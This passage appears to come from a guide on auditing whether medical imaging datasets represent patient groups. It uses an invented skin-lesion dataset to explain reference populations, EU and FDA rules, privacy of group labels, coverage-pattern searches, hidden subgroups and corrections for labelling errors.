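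The disease population would be a bad target for collection, since a dataset that mirrored it would have only 18 photographs of dark skin among its 4,000 malignant ones, giving the model even less to learn from than it has now. Ordinary collection would also be slow. At a rate of 0.45%, the developers would need about 22,000 malignant photographs from the region to get 100 malignant lesions on dark skin without seeking them out. They would do better to go to hospitals that treat many dark-skinned patients.

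Reference figures have gaps too. A cancer registry contains only diagnosed cases. If doctors in the region missed half of the melanomas on dark skin, the true share would be about 0.9%, and the dataset would roughly match it instead of exceeding it. A clinic's records leave out people who need care but can't get it. Alderman and colleagues point out that barriers to health services keep underserved groups out of datasets that developers describe as "real-world". A dataset that perfectly matches the clinic's records could therefore reproduce that exclusion.

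Alderman and colleagues define the intended-use population as the one the supplier or manufacturer specifies. A company could therefore remove the mismatch without adding any photographs, by stating that its model is only for lighter skin. That statement would be honest, but it would exclude a fifth of the clinic's patients.

### Where the reference figures come from

A census is large and usually public, but it may lack the attribute the auditor needs. The US census records race but not skin tone, and the French census does not record race. Disease registries record diagnoses carefully but often lack the needed attribute too. In the skin example, the simplest solution is to measure skin tone at the clinic. If staff recorded it for 400 randomly chosen patients and found that 80 (20%) had dark skin, the 95% confidence interval would be about 16% to 24%, far above the dataset's 4%.

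Asking people about themselves is generally better than guessing from their appearance, and a classifier's guesses add their own errors. Sony AI used self-reports for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it described in *Nature* in 2025. The benchmark has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. They gave informed consent, were paid, and can withdraw their images later.

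Sony AI built FHIBE, an image dataset, to test computer-vision models for bias. It shows that developers can collect detailed personal attributes with permission, though this takes much more effort per image than copying photographs from the web. FHIBE is not a random sample of any country's population, so an auditor can't use it to find out how common a group is, and it contains no biopsied skin lesions. An auditor of the skin dataset could borrow its consent procedure but would still need the clinic's own figures.

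### What the rules and guidance require

The EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for "high-risk" systems, which can include medical devices, to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors" (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 10* page). The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used, and take account of the geographical and other features of the setting. Developers must identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them.

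This wording suggests comparing the skin model's training data with the clinic's patients, or at least with the patients for whom the developer intends the model. It does not specify which groups to check, how many examples each needs, or whether "representative" means matching shares, coverage or equal numbers. For example, it is unclear from the article whether 4% is enough when the clinic's share is 20%.

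The technical detail is supposed to come from standards. *Standardised bias?* argues that the Act leaves many of its difficult questions about bias to European standards bodies. One draft standard, described in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, is meant to define metrics and a method for assessing representativeness.

Delays in preparing such standards are one reason the EU postponed the requirements. As of December 2026, Article 10 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some biometric systems, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices. A skin model already on the market by then will generally be exempt until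 its developer significantly changes its design. The Commission may also limit the requirements for products whose own safety laws give equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

The same regulation moved developers' permission to process sensitive data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. This permission already applies, so developers can prepare before the duty begins. It now also covers, under similar conditions, organisations that use high-risk systems and developers and users of other AI systems, though it does not oblige them to look for bias.

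The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate. The developer has to restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why the processing was necessary, and delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. These conditions could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor or to repeat an audit later. Article 4a does not specify whether a skin tone rating counts as data about racial or ethnic origin.

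Alderman and colleagues' recommendations, known as STANDING Together, are voluntary and apply to health data in any country. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Participants voted on draft items in three online rounds and a final meeting, where an item needed at least 70% support, and 29 recommendations were approved. Some are for people who assemble datasets and cover documenting who is in the data and what its limitations are. Others are for developers and cover looking for biases that could worsen health inequalities. Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist. The choice of groups depends on the context, and there is no minimum share or number, so two careful teams could follow the recommendations and reach different conclusions about the same data.

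In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some health-care AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. The FDA's most relevant guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a non-binding draft marked "Not for Implementation". The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, summarises it as encouraging developers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor devices after sale. As summarised, the draft again doesn't specify which groups to include or how many patients are enough.

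The FDA has put this guidance on its "B-list" of documents to finalise. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. A related FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. It covers changes that a developer plans in advance, which could include retraining a skin model on more photographs of dark skin. In an August discussion paper, which sets no requirements, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

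### Privacy and the recording of sensitive attributes

Checking whether a group is missing usually requires recording who belongs to it, and that record can harm the people it describes. A hospital could leak it, or an insurer or government could use it for another purpose. Groups that have been surveilled or discriminated against have particular reason to refuse to give this information, and if many people refuse, the figures will be less accurate.

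One argument for recording group labels is that nobody can correct a shortage they can't see. Another is that leaving out the labels doesn't remove the information. Alderman and colleagues note that algorithms have inferred race without being trained to, and Yang and colleagues could predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray model's embeddings. A developer who records no labels may still build a model that treats groups differently, and will have no way to notice. This justifies having some labels, but not attaching a race or skin-tone label to every record and keeping it indefinitely.

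The auditor could record less by labeling only a random sample of 1,000 of the 20,000 skin photographs, and could store the labels separately and delete them after the count. The sample would contain about 40 photographs of dark skin, enough to show that the share is far below 20%. But only about two of them would show malignant lesions, too few to say much about that group. Checking rare combinations requires labels for more people, at least among the malignant cases.

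Published counts can also make patients identifiable. The skin dataset has only six photographs of malignant lesions on dark skin from patients over 60. If a table also gave the hospital and year, a neighbour or colleague might recognise one of the patients. Hospitals often hide counts this small, but these are the counts the audit is meant to find. A reasonable compromise is to let the auditor see the exact number and publish only that it is below ten.

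European lawmakers have tried to protect privacy while allowing checks for bias. Under a recital to the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the requirement for complete data should not stop developers from using privacy-preserving techniques. The National Law Review reported that when the EU was considering the wider permission to process data that became Article 4a, its data protection authorities recommended that the processing remain strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to robust safeguards.

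## Counting groups by label and where counts fail

The simplest check is to divide a group's share of the dataset by its share of the reference population. In the invented dataset, this share ratio for dark skin is 4% ÷ 20% = 0.2. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match.

### Share ratios and significance tests

The ratio needs a confidence interval, because the clinic's 20% may itself be an estimate. Suppose it comes from the survey of 400 patients, 80 of whom had dark skin. A standard approximation gives the 95% interval by dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96*s*), where

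*s* = √(1/800 − 1/20,000 + 1/80 − 1/400) ≈ 0.106.

The interval runs from 0.16 to 0.25. The last two terms, which come from the survey, make up about nine-tenths of *s*², so surveying more patients would improve precision more than adding photographs.

Auditors can add a goodness-of-fit test, which measures how surprising the counts would be if someone had drawn the photographs at random from the clinic's patients. For each group, the auditor squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results. A random draw of 20,000 would contain about 4,000 photographs of dark skin and 16,000 of lighter skin, so

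χ² = (800 − 4,000)²/4,000 + (19,200 − 16,000)²/16,000 = 2,560 + 640 = 3,200.

With two groups, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 3,200 rules out chance.

The test is a poor guide to whether a gap matters, because its result depends on the size of the dataset. For two groups the formula simplifies to

χ² = *n*(*p* − *q*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *n* is the number of photographs, *p* the group's share of the dataset and *q* its share of the reference population. If the gap stays the same and the dataset grows a hundredfold, so does χ². The table shows how far the share of dark skin has to differ from 20% before the result counts as significant at the usual 5% level.

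| Photographs | Smallest significant gap |
| --- | --- |
| 200 | 5.5 percentage points |
| 20,000 | 0.55 points |
| 2,000,000 | 0.055 points |

If the skin dataset had 3,880 photographs of dark skin (19.4%), χ² would be 4.5. The shortfall would be statistically significant, although only 120 of the expected 4,000 photographs would be missing. A collection of 200 photographs with 30 of dark skin would give 3.1 and pass the test, even though it lacks a quarter of the dark-skin photographs it should have. The share ratios, 0.97 and 0.75, correctly show that the second shortfall is proportionally larger.

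The test is still useful for ruling out chance in small collections. In large ones, the auditor can measure the gap with the square root of χ²/*n*, which does not grow with the dataset. This measure is 0.4 for the real gap in the skin data and 0.015 for the trivial one. A significant result is also less informative than it looks when the developers already know the photographs are not a random sample from the clinic.

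Both the interval and the test assume that the photographs are independent, but photographs of the same patient are not, since they all show the same skin. If the 20,000 photographs came from 5,000 patients with four each, *n* should be 5,000, and χ² would fall to a quarter of its value. Counting patients also shows whether a few people supply most of a group's images, as Weng and colleagues found in the NIH X-rays.

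### Why combinations need their own counts

The share of photographs with each attribute barely limits how many have both. If a dataset has 800 photographs of dark skin and 4,000 of malignant lesions, anywhere from 0 to 800 could show both. We would expect 160 if the attributes were independent, but the dataset has 40. A chi-squared test of independence gives about 117, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84, so chance does not explain the difference, though the rarity of melanoma in dark skin may explain it.

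Counts for every pair of attributes don't determine the counts for combinations of three. Suppose that 200 of the 800 photographs of dark skin show patients over 60, and 40 of the 800 show malignant lesions. If age and malignancy were unrelated among dark-skinned patients, we would expect 40 × 200/800 = 10 of the photographs of malignant lesions to show patients over 60. The dataset has 6. This subgroup is small mainly because the dataset has only 40 photographs of malignant lesions on dark skin, so the developers could not enlarge it much by adjusting the ages alone.

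Counting every combination of labels soon leaves few photographs in each. Six skin types, two sexes, five age bands and eight diagnoses make 6 × 2 × 5 × 8 = 480 cells, or about 42 photographs each on average, but the photographs are spread unevenly. Each skin type has 80 cells, and the dataset has only 100 photographs of type VI, an average of 1.25 per cell. If the minimum is 30 photographs per cell, at most three type VI cells could reach it, and at most 23 type V cells, since type V has 700 photographs. At least 134 of the 480 cells must therefore fall short, however the sexes, ages and diagnoses are distributed.

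Even if each photograph were equally likely to fall in any of the 480 cells, random variation would leave about a dozen cells with fewer than 30 photographs. A list of cells below 30 is therefore a poor starting point for collecting more data unless the auditor can tell which of them belong to a larger pattern.

One response is to summarize the grid with scores. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues, 2025) uses two to audit five face datasets. "Inclusivity" is the fraction of expected categories that appear in the data, calculated separately for age, gender and race and then averaged. "Diversity" is the share of the smallest combination of the three attributes divided by the share of the largest. The skin dataset would get a perfect inclusivity score because it has photographs of every skin type, sex and age band, but its diversity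 score would be zero if even one of the 480 cells were empty. The scores make datasets easy to rank, but you can't tell from either one which patients' photographs are missing.

### Finding the broadest gaps

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, proposed a way to list the gaps without listing every cell with few records. They define a pattern as a choice of values for some attributes, with the others left open. For example, "dark skin, any outcome, over 60" is a pattern, and so is "dark skin". A pattern's coverage is the number of records that match it, and a pattern is uncovered if that number is below a threshold.

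A pattern's parents are the broader patterns formed by dropping one of its fixed attributes. "Dark skin, malignant, over 60" has three parents: "dark skin, malignant", "dark skin, over 60" and "malignant, over 60". A maximal uncovered pattern is an uncovered pattern whose parents are all covered. It is where a shortage first appears as the auditor moves from broad groups to narrow ones.

The skin dataset has one such pattern if the auditor uses two skin tones, two outcomes, two age groups and a threshold of 30. Suppose 7,000 photographs show patients over 60 and 2,000 of those show malignant lesions.

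| Pattern | Photographs | At least 30? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark skin | 800 | Yes |
| Malignant | 4,000 | Yes |
| Over 60 | 7,000 | Yes |
| Dark skin, malignant | 40 | Yes |
| Dark skin, over 60 | 200 | Yes |
| Malignant, over 60 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Dark skin, malignant, over 60 | 6 | No |

An auditor who checked one or two attributes at a time would find nothing wrong. The remaining group, patients aged 60 or under with malignant lesions on dark skin, has 34 photographs and barely meets the minimum.

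Asudeh and colleagues leave the label that a model is meant to predict out of the coverage check, while Shahbazi and colleagues treat including it as optional. Without the label, the narrowest relevant pattern in the table would be "dark skin, over 60", with 200 photographs, and the skin dataset would pass. For a diagnostic model, the auditor should include the label, because a network can't learn what a malignant lesion looks like from 194 benign photographs.

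### How the search avoids counting everything

An attribute with *c* values contributes *c* + 1 options to a pattern, because it can also be left open. The grid of 480 cells therefore gives 7 × 3 × 6 × 9 = 1,134 patterns, which a computer can count almost instantly. With more attributes, the number of patterns becomes unmanageable. Asudeh and colleagues used a dataset of Airbnb listings with 36 yes-or-no attributes, which would give about 150 million billion patterns.

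The search saves work because adding a condition can never increase a count. If only 6 photographs match a pattern, no narrower version of it can match 7. The patterns form a lattice, with the fully open pattern at the top, the single cells at the bottom, and links between each pattern and its parents. The search can therefore ignore everything below an uncovered pattern and treat everything above a covered one as covered.

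Asudeh and colleagues wrote three algorithms that use this rule. Pattern-Breaker starts at the top of the lattice with all 20,000 photographs and adds conditions one at a time. When a pattern's count falls below the threshold, it stops searching that branch. It works well when the gaps are broad, but it must search most of the lattice when they lie near the bottom.

Pattern-Combiner starts with the single cells and adds them together. In the example, it would add the 6 photographs of patients over 60 to the 34 of younger patients to get 40 photographs of malignant lesions on dark skin, without going back to the data. It moves up the lattice only from uncovered patterns, so it is slow when most of the lattice is uncovered.

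The third algorithm, DeepDiver, follows one path down until it reaches an uncovered pattern. If that pattern has an uncovered parent, DeepDiver climbs to an uncovered pattern whose parents are all covered. If it reached "dark skin, malignant, over 60", it would find 40, 200 and 2,000 photographs for the parents and record the pattern as maximal. It could then skip every pattern above or below that one and look elsewhere for the next gap.

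No algorithm can be fast on every dataset, because the list of gaps can be enormous. Asudeh and colleagues prove this with a table in which each record has a single "yes", each in a different column. With 20 records, 20 columns and a threshold of 11, this table has 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns. They also found several thousand in a sample of 1,000 real Airbnb listings, using 13 attributes and a threshold of 50. Most of these involved five or six attributes. Only one involved a single attribute and fewer than 40 involved two, so someone starting with the broadest gaps would reach the important ones early.

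Asudeh and colleagues rely on a person who knows the subject to remove impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, and gaps that don't matter for the application. They also give a method for choosing new records so that each helps fill as many remaining gaps as possible. The skin example has only one gap, which 24 more photographs would fill.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold determines which gaps the auditor reports. At a threshold of 30, the skin dataset's only maximal uncovered pattern is malignant lesions on dark skin in patients over 60. At 50, it is malignant lesions on dark skin at any age, and the narrower pattern disappears from the list because the broader one includes it. At 5, the dataset has no gaps. An auditor who publishes the list should include the threshold and preferably the counts.

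Besides the rule of thumb of around 30, Asudeh and colleagues cite advice from survey research to sample 20 to 50 people from each minor subgroup. Both rules are for estimating an average, not for teaching a network to recognise a disease.

Asudeh and colleagues tested the threshold on a prediction task, using criminal records of 6,889 people published by the news organisation ProPublica. With a threshold of 10, every sex, age band, race and marital status was covered on its own, but their combinations contained 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved two attributes. One pattern was widowed Hispanic people, of whom there were only two. Both had reoffended several times, so a model could learn that all widowed Hispanic people reoffend.

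They then trained a decision tree, a simple classifier, to predict reoffending. The dataset had 100 Hispanic women. They set aside 20 for testing and put 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the others in the training data. With none, the classifier got fewer than half of the 20 test cases right. Adding more Hispanic women improved its accuracy on those cases, with smaller gains after about 40, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76%. The researchers see this as consistent with the rule of 30.

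The experiment shows that overall accuracy can hide the effect of an empty group, but gives only weak support for any particular number. With 20 test cases, one person changes accuracy by 5 percentage points, and an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. When the researchers removed other groups entirely, accuracy fell to 39% for women and 59% for men of "other races". They suggest that the men resembled the rest of the data more closely. A threshold that suits one group may therefore be wrong for another.

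For test data, the auditor can work out a threshold from the precision required. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, did this for software that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. To measure a detection rate of about 90% to within 5 points, a study needs at least 139 infected patients of each sex. The usual formula for a proportion gives the same number:

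1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138.3.

If a tenth of patients have tuberculosis, that means about 1,400 patients of each sex. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets that Walston and colleagues examined were probably too small to compare men with women. The skin developers would need 139 malignant lesions on dark skin just for testing, but they have 40 altogether. At the current malignancy rate of 5%, they would need 2,780 photographs of dark skin to get 139. There is no equally simple formula for the number a network needs for training.

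Age is also a problem because the auditor has to divide it into bands. Shahbazi and colleagues point out that a boundary between 35 and 36 would put two very similar people in different groups. Suppose that 25 of the 34 younger patients with malignant lesions on dark skin were between 55 and 60. Moving the boundary from 60 to 55 would raise the older group from 6 to 31 and apparently fix the shortage, but it would leave the younger group with 9. Shahbazi and colleagues also describe a method without bands, which counts the records within a fixed distance of each possible case, so a 61-year-old's photograph also counts towards the coverage of a 59-year-old. The auditor then has to choose the distance as well as the threshold.

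### Subgroups that no label marks

Every method so far counts recorded values. A dataset can have plenty of examples of each class, and of each demographic group within it, and still have very few of some unrecorded subgroup that affects performance.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their example is a cancer detector that performs well overall but consistently misses a rare, aggressive type. Their clearest medical evidence comes from the NIH X-rays, where about 80% of the test patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain. A network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The patients without a drain are the ones who may still need treatment. The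 NIH labels don't include drains, so counting by label could not have singled these patients out.

Scarcity is only one of the causes they describe. A network can also perform badly on a subgroup because the subgroup's labels are often wrong, because the signs of disease are subtle, or because the network relies on an accidental clue, such as the drain. More images of untreated patients should weaken the association between drains and collapsed lungs, but they would not by themselves make a faint edge of lung easier to see.

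Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider three ways to find hidden subgroups. A specialist can draw up a fuller list of subtypes and label the test images with them. Someone can look through a trained model's mistakes for shared features. Or software can cluster the images and compare error rates between clusters. Only the first can be done in full before training, and it depends on the specialist thinking of the right subtypes. For the skin dataset, a dermatologist could list the kinds of melanoma, the parts of the body, and the objects that often appear in photographs, such as rulers and pen marks, and then label a few hundred images to see which are rare.

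Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) developed the clustering approach in *No Subclass Left Behind*. They first train a network on the class labels. They then take its embeddings of the training images, compress them to fewer dimensions, and cluster them separately within each class. They then train a second network that concentrates on whichever cluster has the worst results. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on the worst-off subgroup by up to 22 percentage points, without anyone supplying subgroup labels.

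An auditor could stop before the final step, count the images in each cluster and look at a sample from each. Sohoni and colleagues used skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, among other collections. Nearly half of the benign photographs, but none of the malignant ones, contain a coloured patch next to the lesion. The clusters separated the benign photographs with patches from those without. It is useful to know about the patches before training, because a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless.

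Clustering requires a preliminary network, which reduces the advantage of checking the data first. It also finds only subgroups that are reasonably large and that the network represents differently from the rest of the data. The 6 malignant lesions on dark skin from patients over 60 would probably not form their own cluster among 4,000 malignant photographs. Someone also has to look at each cluster and work out what, if anything, its members have in common.

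Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, measured how much balanced labels can conceal. Their paper is about selecting a small training set from a larger pool. In one experiment they used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs that has 100 classes grouped into 20 broad categories, five to each. They selected 100 photographs, five from each broad category, so a count by category would show perfect balance. When they chose the five at random, the photographs included only about 68 of the 100 classes. Chance predicts nearly the same result, since five random picks from five equally common classes include, on average,

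5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 3.4

of them, or 67 across the 20 categories. Choosing the most typical photographs from each category was worse, with 57 classes. A classifier trained on the random selection identified the class correctly 27% of the time, compared with 47% when Bai and Zhi used the detailed labels to choose one photograph of each class.

Waterbirds is a dataset that researchers made by pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The standard training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The labels record only the kind of bird, so counting them gives 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds but doesn't show that waterbirds on land are scarce.

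Bai and Zhi clustered embeddings of the photographs from a general-purpose network that had not been trained on this task. They then scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The two bird labels scored 0.67, well above the 0.45 threshold they had set in advance for labels that describe the data adequately. The four true subgroups scored 0.40, but calculating that score requires already having the subgroup labels. Bai and Zhi conclude that no statistic computed from the features and the available labels can detect groups that the embeddings hide.

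The high score may result from the imbalance in the data. Bird and background agree in 95% of the standard training photographs, so clusters based entirely on the background would match the bird labels well. Methods that chose photographs by spreading them across the embeddings also did worse than a random choice. With 20 photographs, they reached 21% to 23% accuracy on the worst-off subgroup, compared with 36% for a random choice, 43% for equal numbers of each label and 67% for equal numbers of each true subgroup.

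A limited form of the conclusion follows from logic alone. If two datasets have identical embeddings and labels but differ in which images belong to the hidden subgroup, any calculation that uses only the embeddings and labels must give the same result for both. Bai and Zhi tested for the problem in practice on one artificial dataset with one fixed network, and a score of 0.40 suggests that the embeddings contained some information about the subgroups. Sohoni and colleagues also used Waterbirds, with embeddings from a network trained on the bird labels. Their clusters improved accuracy on the worst-off subgroup, though by less than the true subgroup labels did. An auditor who finds nothing with one network's embeddings should therefore try another's, and should not treat a clean result as proof that nothing is missing.

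### When the records are absent

Counting also fails because many datasets don't record the attributes to be counted. Skin images are among the worst cases. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, found 21 openly available datasets with 106,950 images. Age, sex and part of the body were available for about three-quarters of the images, but ethnicity for only 1.3% and Fitzpatrick skin type for 2.1%. Among the images with a recorded skin type, ten showed brown skin and one showed dark brown or black skin.

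That 2.1% amounts to 2,236 images. They would average fewer than five per cell across the 480-cell grid, even if all of them were also labelled with age, sex and diagnosis. Location is an imperfect substitute for skin type, and only 14 of the 21 datasets gave a country of origin. Eleven of those 14 came entirely from Europe, North America and Oceania.

RSNA notes that public chest X-ray datasets seldom report race or ethnicity either. Competitions are another source of widely used medical images. In *Medical imaging data science competitions should report dataset demographics and evaluate for bias*, Garin, Parekh and colleagues (2023) called on competition organisers to publish the demographics of their data and check for bias.

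Commercial AI products are hard for outsiders to check. Walston and colleagues collected 545 published studies that tested 252 commercial radiology AI products on patients who were not in the development data. The table shows how many of these studies reported the number of patients in each group.

| Attribute | Studies that gave numbers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 366 of 453 | 81% |
| Age bands | 79 of 545 | 14% |
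| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8% |
| Any of the three | 392 of 545 | 72% |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies of organs such as the breast and prostate, where a comparison between men and women would not apply. Of the 45 studies that reported race or ethnicity, 12 acknowledged that most of their patients belonged to one group. Only 77 of the 545 studies gave both the number of patients and the product's results for the same groups, and 8 did so for race or ethnicity. Another 27 gave results by age but not the number of patients in each age band, so readers can't tell whether a poor result for the oldest patients is based on only a few people.

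Later studies were slightly more likely to give some demographic numbers, but Walston and colleagues found no clear increase in how often studies reported results by group. They also found no difference between manufacturer-sponsored studies and others, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. Only one author carried out the search, which may have affected which studies were included. The figures describe test data, so they don't show what data the products were trained on.

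Walston and colleagues also show how little an overall result implies about a small group. If a product detects a fraction *S* of all cases, and a group makes up a fraction *x* of those cases, the detection rate in that group could be as low as

1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This lowest value occurs when all the missed cases belong to the group. With an overall rate of 84%, the rate for a group with 47% of the cases could be 66%, and for a group with 14% of them it could be zero. Malignant lesions on dark skin make up 1% of the malignant photographs in the skin dataset, so a model could miss all of them and still detect 99% of cancers overall.

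The documents that regulators publish may not fill the gap. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, found that none came with complete demographic information or with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products (15%) had results by scanner make. One of them detected 69% of lung nodules on Canon scanners and 65% on GE scanners. Scanner make is worth including in a count of training images because it can affect performance and raises fewer privacy concerns than race.

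An auditor can safely extrapolate from a partial set of labels only if the labelled records were chosen at random. Suppose the skin dataset had skin types for only 420 of its 20,000 photographs (2.1%, as in the public archives), and 17 of those 420 (4%) showed dark skin. If doctors had recorded skin type mainly when it was unusual for their clinic, or only at one hospital, the rest of the collection could look quite different. Without any assumption about the other 19,580 photographs, the auditor would know only that between 0.1% and 98% of the whole collection shows dark skin. To narrow that range, the auditor has to label a random sample, infer the missing labels, or estimate the shares from a control set.

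## Estimating group shares without group labels

Suppose the skin dataset had 20,000 photographs with diagnoses but no record of skin type. People or software could still judge skin tone from the images, and that may be enough to tell whether the share of dark skin is anywhere near the clinic's 20%. Both will make some mistakes, and for a small group, even a low error rate can mean that most of the images assigned to the group don't belong to it.

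### Labelling a random sample by hand

The simplest method is to draw 200 photographs at random and have people label the skin type in each. At a minute per photograph, that takes a little over three hours. If 8 of the 200 show dark skin, the estimated share is 4%. Wilson's method, which suits small shares, gives the 95% confidence interval as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

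with *p* = 0.04, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96. The interval runs from about 2.0% to 7.7%, which rules out 20%.

The width of the interval depends on how many photographs people label and hardly at all on the size of the collection, so 200 labels would give about the same interval for a collection of 400 million photographs. To estimate a 4% share to within one percentage point, the auditor would need about 1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01² ≈ 1,475 labels.

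A sample of 200 would probably include no malignant lesions on dark skin. Since the diagnoses are recorded, the auditor could instead draw all 200 from the 4,000 malignant photographs. If 2 of them showed dark skin, the interval would be 0.3% to 3.6%, or roughly 11 to 143 photographs in the whole collection. Because that range includes 100, the auditor still could not tell whether the subgroup reaches a minimum of 100. Labelling all 4,000 would answer the question but take about 67 hours.

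Labellers make mistakes too. If they label 2% of the lighter-skinned photographs as dark-skinned, about 4 of the 8 photographs labelled dark-skinned in the first sample could be errors. The confidence interval doesn't account for these errors, which is another reason to have several people label each photograph.

### Inferring labels and correcting the count

A classifier can label all 20,000 photographs in minutes. Its sensitivity is the fraction of dark-skinned photographs it labels as dark, and its specificity is the fraction of lighter-skinned photographs it labels as lighter. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the skin dataset would come out like this:

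| True skin tone | Labelled dark | Labelled lighter | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Lighter | 960 | 18,240 | 19,200 |
| Total | 1,640 | 18,360 | 20,000 |

The apparent share of dark skin is 1,640/20,000, or 8.2%, twice the true share. The lighter-skinned group is so large that the 5% of it mislabelled as dark outnumbers the whole dark-skinned group, so most of the photographs labelled dark are mistakes.

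The auditor can correct the total without knowing which labels are wrong. If *p* is the true share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the apparent share *q* is the true positives plus the false positives:

*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) = (0.082 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.04.

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

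The correction is only as accurate as the error rates the auditor uses. Suppose the specificity on these photographs is 0.93, perhaps because the lighting is dimmer than in the classifier's test images. The apparent share would be 0.034 + 0.07 × 0.96 = 10.1%, and an auditor who still assumed 0.95 would get (0.1012 − 0.05)/0.80 = 6.4%. This exceeds the true share of 4% by more than half, though it is still far below 20%. Among the malignant photographs, the same mistake would turn a true share of 1% into 3.5%. The auditor would estimate 139 malignant lesions on dark skin instead of 40, and the subgroup would wrongly pass a minimum of 100.

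Measuring the specificity on the collection itself avoids this problem but requires more hand labels. With 200 labelled photographs of lighter skin, the auditor would know the specificity to within about 3 percentage points, and that uncertainty alone would put the corrected share off by up to about 3.6 points either way. Labelling a plain random sample of 200 photographs would estimate the share more precisely.

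Using the classifier to choose which photographs to check is more efficient. The auditor hand-labels 100 photographs that the classifier labelled dark and 100 that it labelled lighter, finds the fraction of each sample that shows dark skin, and averages the two fractions, weighted by the sizes of the classifier's groups. In the example, the expected estimate is 0.082 × 0.415 + 0.918 × 0.0065 ≈ 0.04. The margin of error is roughly 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a plain random sample of the same size, and the auditor doesn't have to rely on anyone else's figures for sensitivity and specificity.

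### Tests that allow for classifier errors

*Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) presents a statistical test that accounts for the classifier's accuracy. The researchers audited 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Three people labelled every image by sex and Fitzpatrick skin type, so the researchers could compare their method with a full count. They merged types III and IV, which the labellers could hardly tell apart.

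Their network, trained with hand labels for an eighth of the generated faces, assigned 76% of those faces to the right skin type. Its accuracy on the celebrities never exceeded 65%. Networks trained on one collection also did poorly on the other, so taking error rates from a different dataset is risky. Training also requires substantial hand labeling. Hand labels for 1,250 randomly chosen images, an eighth of the collection, would be enough to estimate a 4% share to within about 1.1 points without a network.

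One of their tests compares a group's share with a target. If the network is right for a fraction *A* of the images, the researchers replace a random 1 − *A* of its labels with labels drawn from the target distribution. They then apply three standard tests, repeat the process several times and take the median p-value of each test. They treat the share as different from the target if at least two of the three tests reject a match. Across 135 comparisons, they accepted the target 20 times with this adjustment and 6 times without it.

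The adjustment makes rejection less likely, but it doesn't bring the share closer to the truth. In the skin example, the classifier is right for 94.6% of photographs. Replacing the other 5.4% with labels drawn from the clinic's distribution gives an expected share of

0.946 × 0.082 + 0.054 × 0.20 ≈ 8.8%,

which is further from the true 4% than the uncorrected 8.2%. With 20,000 photographs the test would still reject 20%, but it could miss a smaller shortage. An auditor who wants to know the share should use the algebraic correction or a hand-labelled sample.

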